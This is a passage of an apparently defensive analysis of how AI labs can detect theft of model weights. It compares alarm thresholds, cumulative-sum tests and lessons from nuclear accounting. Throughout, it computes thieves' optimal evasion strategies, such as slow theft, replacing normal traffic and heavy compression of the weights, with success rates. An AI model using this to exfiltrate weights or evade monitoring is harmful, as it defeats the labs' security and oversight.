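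Whether a thief replaces normal traffic or adds to it makes the largest difference. With the best random thresholds, an insider who replaces the traffic gets nearly seven times as much as one who adds to it. Knowing the host's group matters much less. An insider gets at most 27% more than an outsider if both replace the traffic, and at most 14% more if both add to it. Durkota and colleagues therefore suggest confirming that normal traffic is still present, for example by scheduling fake transfers and checking that they arrive. A lab could also investigate a server whose legitimate traffic drops while its total stays the same.

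Insiders took about 42% more under fixed thresholds than under random ones. Part of this difference may come from the spacing of the available thresholds. Each was four times the one below it, so a defender using fixed thresholds often had to leave part of the false-alarm budget unused, while one using random thresholds could use all of it. Fixed thresholds would probably do better on a finer scale.

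These amounts depend heavily on the discount factor. An insider who replaces the normal traffic and stays at a fixed threshold never triggers an alarm, and the total of 33.6 MB, equivalent to ten windows at an average of 3.4 MB, is finite only because later data counts for less. Data stolen a week later counts for 5% as much as data stolen now, so the table greatly understates what a patient thief could take. Durkota (2018), in *Game Theoretic Approach to Security Configuration Problems*, explains that a higher discount factor or a smaller budget made the outsider's problem too large to solve within two hours.

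A thief who copied 3.4 MB every six hours would need more than 700 years to copy a 3.6-terabyte model. The servers that run a model send out far more data than an employee's Google Drive account, so a lab would have to repeat the calculation with its own traffic. The comparisons between defences are more likely than the amounts to apply to a lab's servers.

### Why one rule for every host does badly

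The "same quantile" defence sets each group's threshold at the level that its normal traffic exceeds 1% of the time. Every group then has the same false-alarm rate, which looks fair, but the heaviest uploaders get very high thresholds.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. The quiet users exceed 1 MB in 1% of windows, and the heavy users exceed 100 MB in 1%. If these are the thresholds, an insider who replaces the normal traffic takes 50.5 MB per window on average. The defender could instead lower the heavy users' threshold to 40 MB, which they exceed in 1.9% of windows, and raise the quiet users' threshold to 5 MB, which they exceed in 0.1%. The overall false-alarm rate would still be 1%, but the insider would take only 22.5 MB on average. In the case study, the best defence against insiders who add to the normal traffic also lowered the thresholds for the most active groups and raised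 them for the quieter groups.

A single threshold for everyone has the opposite fault, because it must be high enough for the heavy users and so leaves a thief on a quiet user's computer plenty of room to send data without raising an alarm. Durkota and colleagues also treated all users as one group and chose the best random thresholds for it. Insiders still got 63.3 MB by replacing the traffic and 13.0 MB by adding to it. Most of the improvement over the simple rules therefore came from treating the groups differently, and randomising added a smaller gain.

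The best defence against outsiders also takes their learning into account. An outsider who adds to the traffic starts at about 1 MB per window and speeds up after learning more about the host. The defender sets thresholds of about 1 MB for the two quietest groups, which contain 31% of the users, and almost always catches a thief there in the first window. The defender stays within the false-alarm budget by raising the thresholds for two other groups.

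Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, reach a similar conclusion for an attacker who can attack several systems at once. In their model, an alarm on any system reveals the attack, and each false alarm adds to the defender's losses instead of counting against a fixed budget. In an example with three computers, the defender's losses were at least 8% higher with the best single threshold for all of them than with a separate threshold for each. In a model of a water network with 18 pressure sensors, the difference was at least 18%.

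Laszka and colleagues also prove that, when the thresholds are optimal, every system is part of at least one of the attacker's best attacks. If the attacker had no reason to attack a system, the defender could raise that system's threshold and have fewer false alarms. A lab could use this result to check its own settings. If no sensible thief would choose a link, that link is probably using up part of the false-alarm budget that would be more useful elsewhere.

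Steady traffic helps the defender here, as it does in Caulfield's game. When Durkota simulated a single user, the thief stole more as the user's uploads became less predictable, even against the best random thresholds.

### Preparing for the wrong thief

A defender who does not know which kind of thief to expect may choose the wrong probabilities. For insiders, the expected hauls in megabytes are:

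| Defence | Against an insider who adds | Against an insider who replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Random, prepared for adding | 3.6 | 26.6 |
| Random, prepared for replacing | 5.9 | 23.7 |
| Fixed | 5.0 | 33.6 |

If the defender prepares for an insider who replaces traffic but the insider adds to it instead, the loss rises by 66%. The opposite mistake raises it by only 12%. In megabytes, the two increases are similar, at 2.4 and 2.9, so preparing for replacement gives the lower average loss if the probability of replacement is above about 45%. The random defence prepared for adding does better than fixed thresholds against both kinds of insider, but the one prepared for replacement does worse than fixed thresholds against an insider who adds.

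The largest error in the case study occurs when the defender prepares for an insider who replaces the traffic but faces an outsider who adds to it. The outsider could then get up to 8.3 MB, compared with up to 3.3 MB under the right defence, an increase of 150%. Both figures are upper bounds, but the outsider can get at least 5.6 MB against the wrong defence, so the increase is at least about 70%.

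Confusing outsiders with insiders matters less if the defender knows whether the theft adds to normal traffic or replaces it. Durkota estimates that outsiders steal about 34% more on average against the insider defence than against the best outsider defence when they add to the traffic, and 25% more when they replace it. His worst case for replacement is 76%, but the true figure cannot exceed 27%. This is because an outsider can steal no more than 23.7 MB against the insider defence, the amount a fully informed insider gets, and even the best outsider defence lets through at least 18.7 MB. A lab could therefore use the much faster insider calculation as a first approximation.

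Another option is to include the uncertainty about the attacker in the game. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) does this for industrial control systems. The defender assigns a probability to each goal the attacker might have, and can also assign one to there being no attacker. A linear program then finds the probability of using each threshold that works best on average. A lab would still have to estimate how likely each type of thief is, and it has few past thefts to go on.

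### What secrecy adds

Durkota and colleagues assume that the thief knows the defender's probabilities. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should work even if the enemy knows how it operates. Guo, An and colleagues, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, object that this kind of assumption overestimates what attackers can observe. The assumption is safe for Durkota and colleagues' defender, even though an outsider may have no way to learn the probabilities, because a thief who knows less cannot expect to get more. In the example with thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 GB, the thief averages at most 1.33 GB per window at any speed, whatever the thief believes.

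Hiding the probabilities therefore helps only if the thief guesses badly. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies (2017)* explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy in advance neither hurts nor helps. Lin and colleagues prove the same for their sensor game when one side's losses are proportional to the other's gains.

If false alarms count towards the defender's losses, the defender may even benefit from revealing the probability of each threshold. In Lisý and colleagues' tests, random thresholds reduced those losses by 15% on average when the attacker knew the probabilities in advance and by 9% when both sides chose at the same time. An attacker who knows how often the low thresholds occur can settle on a weaker attack, whereas one who has to guess also randomises, which increases the defender's losses.

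Some defenders do not know whether the attacker can observe their strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games (2014)* models this case by giving the attacker a fixed chance of seeing the probabilities in that strategy. In its experiments with an attacker who has a single resource, the best strategy to commit to was usually also an equilibrium strategy for simultaneous play, so the defender did not need to know whether the attacker could observe it. This often does not hold when the attacker has several resources, as a thief who controls many hosts would.

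The threshold actually in use needs to stay secret. If the thief in the example learns it, the haul per window is 1, 2 or 4 GB with equal probability, and the average of 2.33 GB is worse for the defender than a fixed, public threshold of 2 GB. An insider on the security team might be able to read the current setting, so a lab that randomises has to restrict access to it more tightly than to the rest of the monitoring system.

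Partial leaks matter as well. *Security Games with Information Leakage (2015)* gives an example with four targets and two guards, in which the attacker can see whether one particular target has a guard. Two random schedules protect each target equally often, but one does better because the leak reveals less about the other targets. By the same reasoning, a lab should draw each host's threshold independently at random, so that a thief who discovers one learns nothing about the others.

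Drawing a new threshold in every window would help too. Durkota and colleagues' defender keeps the first draw, so a thief who replaces traffic at a constant speed and survives one window is safe from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total haul in the example is 20 GB with the fixed threshold, 13.3 GB with one random draw, and 10 GB with a new draw in every window. Redrawing leaves the false-alarm rate at 1%. It also helps against a thief who adds to the traffic at a constant speed, because the thief then faces the average risk in every window and can no longer profit from a lucky first draw.

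Umsonst and colleagues draw a new threshold at the start of each period, independently of earlier ones, so an attacker who studies past periods learns only the probability of each threshold. They assume that the attack fits within one period and that frequent changes are expensive for large infrastructure. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, include the cost of changing thresholds in the defender's decision. A lab could probably change a number in its monitoring software easily, so it could redraw often. But a thief who replaces the normal traffic and stays at or below the lowest threshold would still never set off an alarm.

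## Slow theft and monitors with memory

The alarm rules in the last two sections test each window of traffic separately, which favours a patient thief who adds a little stolen data to every window.

Suppose a server's daily outbound traffic has a known mean and a standard deviation (σ) of 50 GB, and that the days are independent. A thief wants to copy 1,000 GB in 42 days, which adds about 24 GB, or 0.48σ, to each day. If the alarm is set at 3.09σ above the mean, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% each day and 4% over the 42 days. The theft raises the daily chance of an alarm only to 0.45%, so the thief is caught about 17% of the time.

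If the lab adds up the traffic from all 42 days instead, the stolen data accumulate in full, while the random highs and lows of normal traffic partly cancel. The variances of independent days add, so the standard deviation of the total is 50 × √42, or 324 GB. The theft now equals 3.1 standard deviations. An alarm set 563 GB above the expected total has the same 4% chance of a false alarm and detects the theft about 91% of the time.

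### The square-root rule

For a theft of V spread over n windows, a test of the total detects the theft with probability

1 − β = Φ(V/(σ√n) − z_α),

where z_α is the number of standard deviations that chance alone exceeds with probability α. Solving for V gives the amount a thief can take at a fixed risk:

V = (z_α + z_β)·σ√n.

This is the square-root rule. A thief who takes four times as long can steal only twice as much at the same risk. Against a separate alarm for each window, the amount grows almost in proportion to time. The table shows how much a thief can take with a 50% risk of detection if σ is 50 GB a day and the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is always 4%:

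| Length of theft | Daily alarm | Alarm on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 420 GB | 230 GB |
| 42 days | 2,000 GB | 560 GB |
| 168 days | 7,000 GB | 1,130 GB |
| 365 days | 14,400 GB | 1,660 GB |

When the monitor tests the total, doubling the size of the file quadruples the time needed to steal it, whereas in Caulfield's game the time only roughly doubled. At the same 50% risk, stealing a 3.6-terabyte model would take 4.7 years. If the thief can compress the model 16-fold, the time falls by a factor of 256, to less than a week. Halving σ would quadruple the time.

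The same rule holds in covert communication, where a sender tries to transmit a message by radio without a listener noticing. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that the number of bits the sender can hide in n uses of a noisy channel grows no faster than √n. If the sender tries to exceed this rate, as n grows, either the listener detects the transmission almost certainly or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that this limit arises because the total power of the noise over n observations varies randomly by an amount proportional to √n, and the signal has to fit within that variation.

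*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (2019) proves a version for network traffic. If packets arrive independently at an average rate λ, a sender can hide on the order of √(λT) extra packets in a period T. On a link that carries a million packets a second, √(λT) is about 294,000 packets over one day, or 0.44 GB at 1,500 bytes each. Real traffic varies far more than independent arrivals would, so a lab has to measure σ rather than derive it from the packet rate.

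### When the start date is unknown

The 91% chance of detection in the example depends on the lab adding up exactly the days of the theft. If the lab tests fixed blocks of 42 days and the theft falls half in one block and half in the next, each total contains only 500 GB of stolen data, and the chance of detection falls to 67%.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) test has no fixed blocks. Let y_t be the traffic in window t, measured in standard deviations above the mean. The monitor keeps a score

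S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + y_t − k)

and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level. In normal times, the allowance k pulls the score back towards zero. A theft that adds more than k per window makes it climb. The best k is half the amount that the thief adds.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an adversary who knows how often the defender accepts false alarms. Let μ be the speed in standard deviations per window and γ the average number of windows between false alarms. For a CUSUM tuned to that speed,

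γ = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1) and average delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1),

where h is the alarm level, measured on a scale of statistical evidence. The formulas describe continuous monitoring, but they are also close for separate windows if the thief is slow. In the 42-day example, with one false alarm per 1,000 days, the average time to an alarm is 33 days. With the daily alarm it is 224.

The thief's average haul is the speed times the delay. Ramtin and colleagues proved that it grows as √γ at most, and that the thief achieves this with a speed proportional to 1/√γ. Numerically, the best speed is about 3.3σ/√γ and the haul about 0.77σ√γ. The next table compares this with the earlier results for a single link and unlimited time:

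| Windows between false alarms | Best speed, separate windows | Haul, separate windows | Best speed, CUSUM | Haul, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 (2σ alarm) | 0.48σ | 7.0σ | 0.50σ | 5.1σ |
| 161 (2.5σ alarm) | 0.40σ | 22σ | 0.26σ | 9.8σ |
| 741 (3σ alarm) | 0.34σ | 87σ | 0.12σ | 21σ |
| 31,600 (4σ alarm) | 0.25σ | 2,800σ | 0.02σ | 137σ |

If a lab halves its false alarms, a thief can take only 41% more when the monitor is a CUSUM, but almost twice as much when the monitor has no memory. Memory therefore helps most when false alarms have to be rare, and helps little when a lab can tolerate one every 44 windows.

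In practice, the defender doesn't know the thief's speed, but can tune the test for 3.3σ/√γ, the speed that would do the most harm. That is also the thief's best constant speed against this test, so neither side gains by changing. A thief who goes half as fast gets only 9% less, and one who goes twice as fast only 4% less.

In the earlier example of a steadier network, the model's weights amounted to 72σ and a thief could expect to get 68% of them past a 3σ alarm. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms reduces that to at most 29%. In the more variable network, a CUSUM doesn't solve the problem, because the whole model is only 7.2σ and a thief can take 21σ on average.

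The thief needs to know γ to choose the best speed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, extends the analysis to separate observations. If the thief's speed is fixed, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, but a thief who knows γ and slows down accordingly can make the delay grow in proportion to γ itself. The lab therefore has a reason to keep the false-alarm budget secret, although it should not rely on the thief's ignorance.

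### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1970s. They need to know whether a plant's operator is diverting plutonium or uranium, but nobody can measure the material perfectly. At the end of each period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

starting stock + net inflow − final stock.

In nuclear material accounting, an inspector compares the amount of material that should be present with the amount measured. Without losses or measurement errors, the difference would be zero. An operator who wants to divert a certain amount can take it all at once (abrupt diversion) or in small portions (protracted diversion). The inspector chooses a test with an agreed probability of a false alarm. The survey by Avenhaus and colleagues presents this as one of the two main inspection problems it solves.

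Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, compared one material balance per year with several, each with its own test. They proved that one balance always gives the higher overall chance of detection if the total false-alarm probability is the same. In their numerical example, the measurement error is about 8 kg over the year. With a 5% false-alarm probability and a diversion of 32 kg, their formulas give a 99% chance of detection for one annual balance, and about 58% for twelve monthly balances if the operator takes an equal amount each month.

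Testing each month and discarding the results wastes information. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) presents a theorem showing that no other way of combining the monthly results beats the simple total against an operator who chooses the best plan. The theorem assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with known variances and correlations, that the operator fixes the whole plan at the start, and that only the final verdict matters. The operator's best plan is to take more in periods that contribute more to the variance of the total, and the most powerful test against that plan uses only the total. If the test uses only the total, every plan that removes the same amount has the same chance of detection, so the operator cannot gain by changing the timing.

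A better test also lowers the penalty needed to deter a thief. As in the small inspection game, the penalty times the chance of detection must exceed the prize times the chance of escape. For the theft of 1,000 GB in 42 days, deterrence requires a penalty of nearly five times the prize with the daily alarm, whereas one tenth of the prize is enough with the test of the total.

The drawback of testing a total is that the result comes late. Avenhaus and Frick found that the expected time to detection is shortest at some intermediate number of balances, because more frequent balances give the inspector earlier chances to notice a diversion but make each test weaker. They suggested first setting a minimum probability of detection and then testing as often as that minimum allows.

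Avenhaus and Zamir included the value of early detection in a two-period game. If early detection has no value, the inspector waits and tests the sum of both balances. If an early diversion does extra harm, the inspector also sets an alarm threshold for the first period. In one set of their numerical results, quadrupling the extra harm lowered the first-period threshold by a third, and the share diverted in that period fell from 48.5% to 38.5%. But the chance of missing the diversion fell only from 46% to 45%, while false alarms rose from 15% to 17%.

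*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) examines diversions that cross the boundary between two annual balances. If the loss is 3.3 times the standard deviation of the annual balance, an annual test with 5% false alarms detects it 95% of the time when it falls within one year, but only 75% of the time when it is spread over months 7 to 18. In simulations, a CUSUM of the monthly results detected the second pattern 79% of the time. The CUSUM and the annual test together detected it 88% of the time, but the paper also gives 89% for the CUSUM alone, so the gain from combining them is unclear.

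The CUSUM was far better at detecting sudden losses. If half as much material disappeared in a single month, it raised an alarm 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the annual test. A lab has the same reason to run a fast alarm alongside a slow one, and running both weakens each only slightly. If the lab in the 42-day example splits its 4% false-alarm probability equally between the two, the daily threshold rises from 3.09σ to 3.29σ, and the alarm on the 42-day total still detects the slow thief 85% of the time. A thief who took all 1,000 GB in one day would add 20σ and almost certainly set off the daily alarm.

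### When normal traffic drifts

All these results require the defender to know what normal traffic looks like. Caulfield suggests interpreting σ as a measure of how well the defender can predict it. That works for a single window, but for a total across windows it also matters whether the prediction errors cancel. At an AI lab many of them will not, because traffic grows as customers arrive, jumps when a product launches, and tends to be high today if it was high yesterday.

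Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here. The final stock of one period is the starting stock of the next, so if they measure it too low, material seems to be missing in the first period and in surplus in the second. These errors cancel in the total, and they tend to make successive balances negatively correlated. Bowen (1982), in *Evaluation of Simultaneous Testing Procedures for Nuclear Materials Control and Accounting*, simulated small continual thefts and found that cumulative tests did considerably better than a separate test for each period when the correlation was negative. The separate test did better when it was positive, though this may be partly due to its higher false-alarm rate, which Bowen found in every case. Still, a lab should expect positive correlation in its traffic.

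The next table returns to the theft of 1,000 GB in 42 days. In each row, the lab sets the alarm on the total so that the chance of a false alarm is still 4%:

| What the lab knows about normal traffic | Chance of catching the thief |
|---|---|
| The true mean; days are independent | 91% |
| A constant mean, estimated from the previous year | 88% |
| Steady growth, estimated from the previous year | 77% |
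| A constant mean, estimated from the previous 42 days | 67% |
| The true mean, with a correlation of 0.5 between successive days | 53% |
| The true level at the start, which then shifts at random by about 5 GB a day | 28% |
| Steady growth, estimated from the previous 42 days | 18% |

The daily alarm caught the thief 17% of the time, so the last row shows almost no advantage over it. With a year of stable records, most of the advantage remains. If a lab has a year of records but its traffic grows and has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of catching the thief is a little under 40%. Avenhaus and Zamir's theorem implies that no other test of the same deviations from the forecast can guarantee a higher chance in any of these cases, because a thief who knows the pattern of errors can adapt to it.

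Correlation that fades after a few days doesn't change the square-root rule, but it raises the multiplier. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total is about 1.7 times as large. If the lab overlooks this and keeps the alarm at 563 GB, the chance of a false alarm rises from 4% to 15%. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) shows that for radio, correlation in normally distributed noise doesn't change the multiplier. A radio sender can shape the signal to match the noise, whereas stolen files add the same number of bytes to the total no matter when they are sent.

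A lasting error in the baseline does more damage. Suppose the lab's estimate of the daily mean is wrong by the same unknown amount every day, with a standard deviation of τ. The variance of the total is then

nσ² + n²τ².

Once n exceeds (σ/τ)², the second term is larger, and the amount a thief can hide again grows in proportion to time. If average traffic is 1,000 GB a day and the estimate is typically off by 1%, τ is 10 GB and this happens after 25 days. A thief who takes 17 GB a day would have at least an even chance of escaping a 4% test however long it ran, and could copy a 3.6-terabyte model in about seven months. Something similar happens in radio when a jammer makes the background noise unpredictable. An earlier paper cited in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) found that a jammer who knows nothing about the message can allow covert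 communication at a positive rate, which means the hidden amount grows in proportion to n.

Updating the baseline often only partly solves the problem, because recent traffic may already include stolen data. If a theft began before the lab recorded its baseline, the lab will treat the theft as normal traffic. If the baseline follows recent traffic, a thief can achieve much the same effect by gradually increasing the speed of the theft.

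A better approach, used in nuclear accountancy, is to calculate what should have left rather than forecast it from the past. A lab could add up the sizes of the answers and other authorised transfers in its logs and compare the sum with the traffic measured at the network's edge. Growth in demand would raise both figures and so largely cancel out. The comparison could also expose a thief who replaces normal traffic with stolen data, which a test of total volume would miss. It would work only if the thief cannot access the logs, and it would still miss data hidden inside logged answers.

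Errors in this kind of accounting grow with the volume of traffic. Burr and colleagues consider a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures its balance to within 0.3%, or 24 kg. A diversion would have to be about 79 kg (the paper prints 92) to be detected with 95% probability, while inspectors regard 8 kg as a significant quantity. At the rates given earlier, an AI service with a million text-only users sends out about 30 GB a day. An error of 0.3% would be 90 MB. If the same users also receive images, voice and video, 0.3% is about 3.5 terabytes a day, nearly a whole copy of the model.

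## What the thief gains from part of a model

In most of the games so far, including those of Caulfield and of Durkota and colleagues, the thief's gain grows with each byte stolen. This suits customer records, because a thousand stolen records have some value even if the thief doesn't get the other million. Model weights are less useful in pieces, because each layer of a network works on the output of the layer before it.

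### The value of an incomplete copy

Researchers looking for cheaper models have tested what happens when layers are missing. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed layers one at a time from three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held fairly steady at first, then collapsed after the two Llama models had lost roughly 40% of their layers and the Qwen model only about 17%.

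Tasks that need several steps of reasoning suffer more. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model with missing layers solved 0.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.3% for the complete model. Retraining on similar problems raised the score to 51.5% at best. A state could afford far more retraining than these researchers, but that may not be enough, since another model that had lost half its layers reached only about half its original mathematics score after retraining on 94 billion tokens.

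An incomplete copy can still save a thief money. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) value stolen pieces by how much computing it takes to turn them into an equally good model, compared with training one from scratch. They took all the pieces of a billion-parameter model, deliberately made them incompatible, and found that repairing the model still took at least 60% of the original computing. A 40% saving on a $200 million training run would be worth $80 million. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that having the first layers of small image-recognition networks greatly reduced the data needed to train an equivalent network.

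The right payoff therefore depends on the thief. An extortionist may need only enough of the file to prove the theft, and a rival lab could use a large part as a head start. A thief who wants to run the model but cannot train it further needs a complete or nearly complete copy.

### When only a full copy pays

Suppose the file is worthless until all of it is out. Let K be its size in standard deviations of the traffic per window. At speed x, the theft takes K/x windows, and on a single link with threshold T the thief survives each one with probability p = Φ(T − x). The chance of getting the whole file is

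p^(K/x) = exp(−K/H), where H = x/(−ln p).

The thief chooses the speed that maximizes H. This speed is almost the same as in the game where every stolen byte has value, and H is almost equal to the expected haul in that game, because −ln p is close to (1 − p)/p when p is near 1. At a 3σ threshold, the best speed is about 0.34σ and H is 87σ, so the chance of success is about exp(−0.0115·K).

| Threshold | H | Chance of stealing a 1,000σ file | Chance after 16-fold compression |
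|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 7.2σ | practically zero | 0.02% |
| 2.5σ | 22σ | practically zero | 6% |
| 3σ | 87σ | 0.001% | 49% |
| 3.5σ | 440σ | 10% | 87% |
| 4σ | 2,800σ | 70% | 98% |

File size affects the outcome far more here than in Caulfield's game, where it hardly mattered. At a 3σ threshold, compressing the file 16-fold raises the share a thief can expect to steal from 9% to 71%, if the thief gains equally from every byte. For a thief who needs the whole file, it raises the chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to about one in two. It also shortens the theft from four months to eight days if each window lasts an hour.

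A large file is safe only if it is large compared with H. The 3.6-terabyte model in the earlier examples is 7.2σ on a link where σ is half a terabyte an hour, and a thief would get all of it past a 3σ threshold 92% of the time. If the traffic were ten times steadier, the chance would be 44%. K is smaller for a thief who needs only part of the file. For a 1,000σ file, needing only three quarters of it raises the thief's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,600.

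A low chance of success can also deter a thief who has little to lose. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, a thief who values the weights at $200 million should not risk losing more than about $2,000. An intelligence service loses little when a lab catches it, but it probably values its hidden access to the lab's network at more than $2,000. After 16-fold compression, deterring the thief would take a penalty of about $190 million.

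### Setting the threshold for a given size

To keep the thief's chance at 1%, a lab needs H to be at most K/4.6, since exp(−4.6) is 1%. For a 1,000σ file, this gives a threshold of about 3.3σ and, with hourly windows, about four false alarms a year on each link. If the thief can compress the file 16-fold, the threshold has to fall to about 2.3σ, which raises false alarms to nearly 100 a year on each link.

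To weigh the two costs, let A again be the cost of inspecting after every window forever, L the loss from a completed theft and α the false-alarm rate. H is roughly c/α, where c is about 0.11 near a 3.3σ threshold, so the lab minimises

αA + L·exp(−Kα/c).

At the minimum, the thief's chance of success is about cA/(KL). (If this is 1 or more, the alarm costs more than it saves.) A lab that has underestimated its loss tenfold should therefore accept a 0.1% chance of theft instead of 1%, which takes only about seven false alarms a year instead of four.

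Errors about the size of the file are much more serious. If the lab sets its threshold at 3.3σ for a 1,000σ file but the thief can compress it 16-fold, the chance of theft is 75% instead of 1%. A lab can at least study this by trying to compress its own weights.

### Missed thieves and random thresholds

The exponential depends on every alarm ending the theft. If an investigation finds the thief only with probability d, the chance of success becomes roughly

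exp(−dK/H).

For the 1,000σ file and a 3σ threshold, the thief's chance of success rises from 0.001% to 0.3% when investigators find the thief half the time, and to 32% when they find the thief one time in ten. Finding only one thief in ten helps the thief as much as compressing the file tenfold. If investigators find one thief in ten and the thief also compresses the file 16-fold, the chance is 93%.

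This formula also assumes that each investigation has an independent chance of finding the thief. If the analysts can't recognise the thief's method, they will miss it every time. If there is a 20% probability of that, the thief succeeds at least 20% of the time, however large the file and however low the threshold.

The effect of a random threshold also depends on how often the lab redraws it. Suppose a lab picks 2.8σ or 3.3σ with equal probability, which produces 12% more false alarms than a fixed threshold of 3σ. If the lab keeps the first draw for the whole theft, a thief after the 1,000σ file can assume the higher threshold, be right half the time, and succeed in about 0.6% of attempts, compared with 0.001% against the fixed threshold. If the lab redraws in every window, the chance falls to 0.0004%. Under either method, a thief who replaces normal traffic and stays below the lowest threshold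 eventually gets the whole file.

### How far the weights can shrink

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* measured how much worse two small models perform when compressed further than normal use would allow. Compression for normal use has to leave a model that runs quickly, while a thief can repair the model afterwards by retraining it. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives about 25%.

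| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The paper rounds the compression at 1.15 bits up to 16-fold. The larger model did worse at similar compression, but it had only a twentieth as much retraining, so the two are hard to compare. The test may also understate the damage. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model's score fell by only 1.6 points, but the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about a third.

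For larger models, the paper's evidence is indirect. It found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could be reconstructed with little error from 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, but did not test whether the reconstructed model still worked well. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, which is more than a file with 0.1 bits per parameter can hold. According to research cited in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), storing each parameter in 4 bits already reduces this capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

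These are upper limits on what a model can hold, and a frontier model may hold less. A thief may also accept losing rare facts if the model can still write code. Even so, the measured results are a safer basis for planning than the 160-fold figure. With a 1,000σ file and a 3σ threshold, the thief has a 24% chance at 8-fold compression and a 66% chance at 28-fold.

A lab could give its model extra training to make the weights harder to compress. The compression paper reports that this made compression 3–10% harder. Even if that made the stolen file 10% larger, the thief's chance in the 16-fold case would fall only from 49% to 45%.

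Another defence is to keep changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. If this worked perfectly and the lab changed the weights once a day, the thief would have to take the whole file in 24 hourly windows. For the compressed file, that means 2.6σ an hour, and the chance of success at a 3σ threshold would fall from 49% to about 1 in 27,000. But the compression paper reports an easy way to undo its version of this defence for a single layer, although recovering all the layers at once was much harder. Long and colleagues report better results, but only from simulations on small models. The defence also fails if the thief can save one complete copy inside the network and send it out slowly from there.

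### Time to theft at a fixed daily risk

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. It calculates the number of days a theft takes as

t = M·c / (E·N·s),

where M is the size of the model in bits and c the fraction left after compression. E is the output per user per day, N the number of user accounts the thief controls, and s the share of their output that can carry stolen data. With a daily probability of detection p, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^t.

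For the 3.6-terabyte model, the paper assumes up to 200,000 accounts, a share of at most 10% and a daily risk of 0.1%. If the service sends only text, at 240,000 bits per user per day, the thief can take 600 megabytes a day. The results at the upper limits are:

| Output of the service | Days, uncompressed | Success | Days, compressed 32-fold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 | 0.25% | 188 | 83% |
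| Text and images | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.2 | 99.98% |

Compression greatly reduces the time needed to steal a model from a text-only service, but it makes almost no difference for a service that also sends voice, because even the full model can be stolen in a week. The 32-fold figure is slightly more compression than the paper tested for accuracy.

The success formula has the same form as exp(−K/H), with H equal to the amount stolen per day divided by the daily risk, p. Here H is 600 gigabytes, a sixth of the model, so the chance of success is exp(−6), or 0.25%. The calculation is not yet a game, because p does not depend on the thief's speed. The result also depends heavily on p, which the paper calls highly situational. Raising the daily risk from 0.1% to 1% would cut the 188-day theft's chance of success from 83% to 15%.

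### When newer models reduce the prize

A thief who needs months may end up with a model no better than those available for free. Some developers publish their weights, and these open-weight models follow the best closed ones fairly closely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. A thief who started on the day of a model's release and took 188 days would typically finish after an equally capable model was free to download.

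The gap is wider for some uses. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months. All these figures compare publicly available models. Stealing an unreleased model would give the thief a longer lead.

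Falling value affects the thief like an extra risk of detection in each window. If the prize loses a fraction λ of its value per window, the thief maximises x/(λ − ln p) instead of x/(−ln p), and so steals faster. With hourly windows, stealing the compressed 62.5σ file takes about a week, so if the prize's value halves every 90 days, the thief's expected gain falls only from 49% to 46% of the original value.

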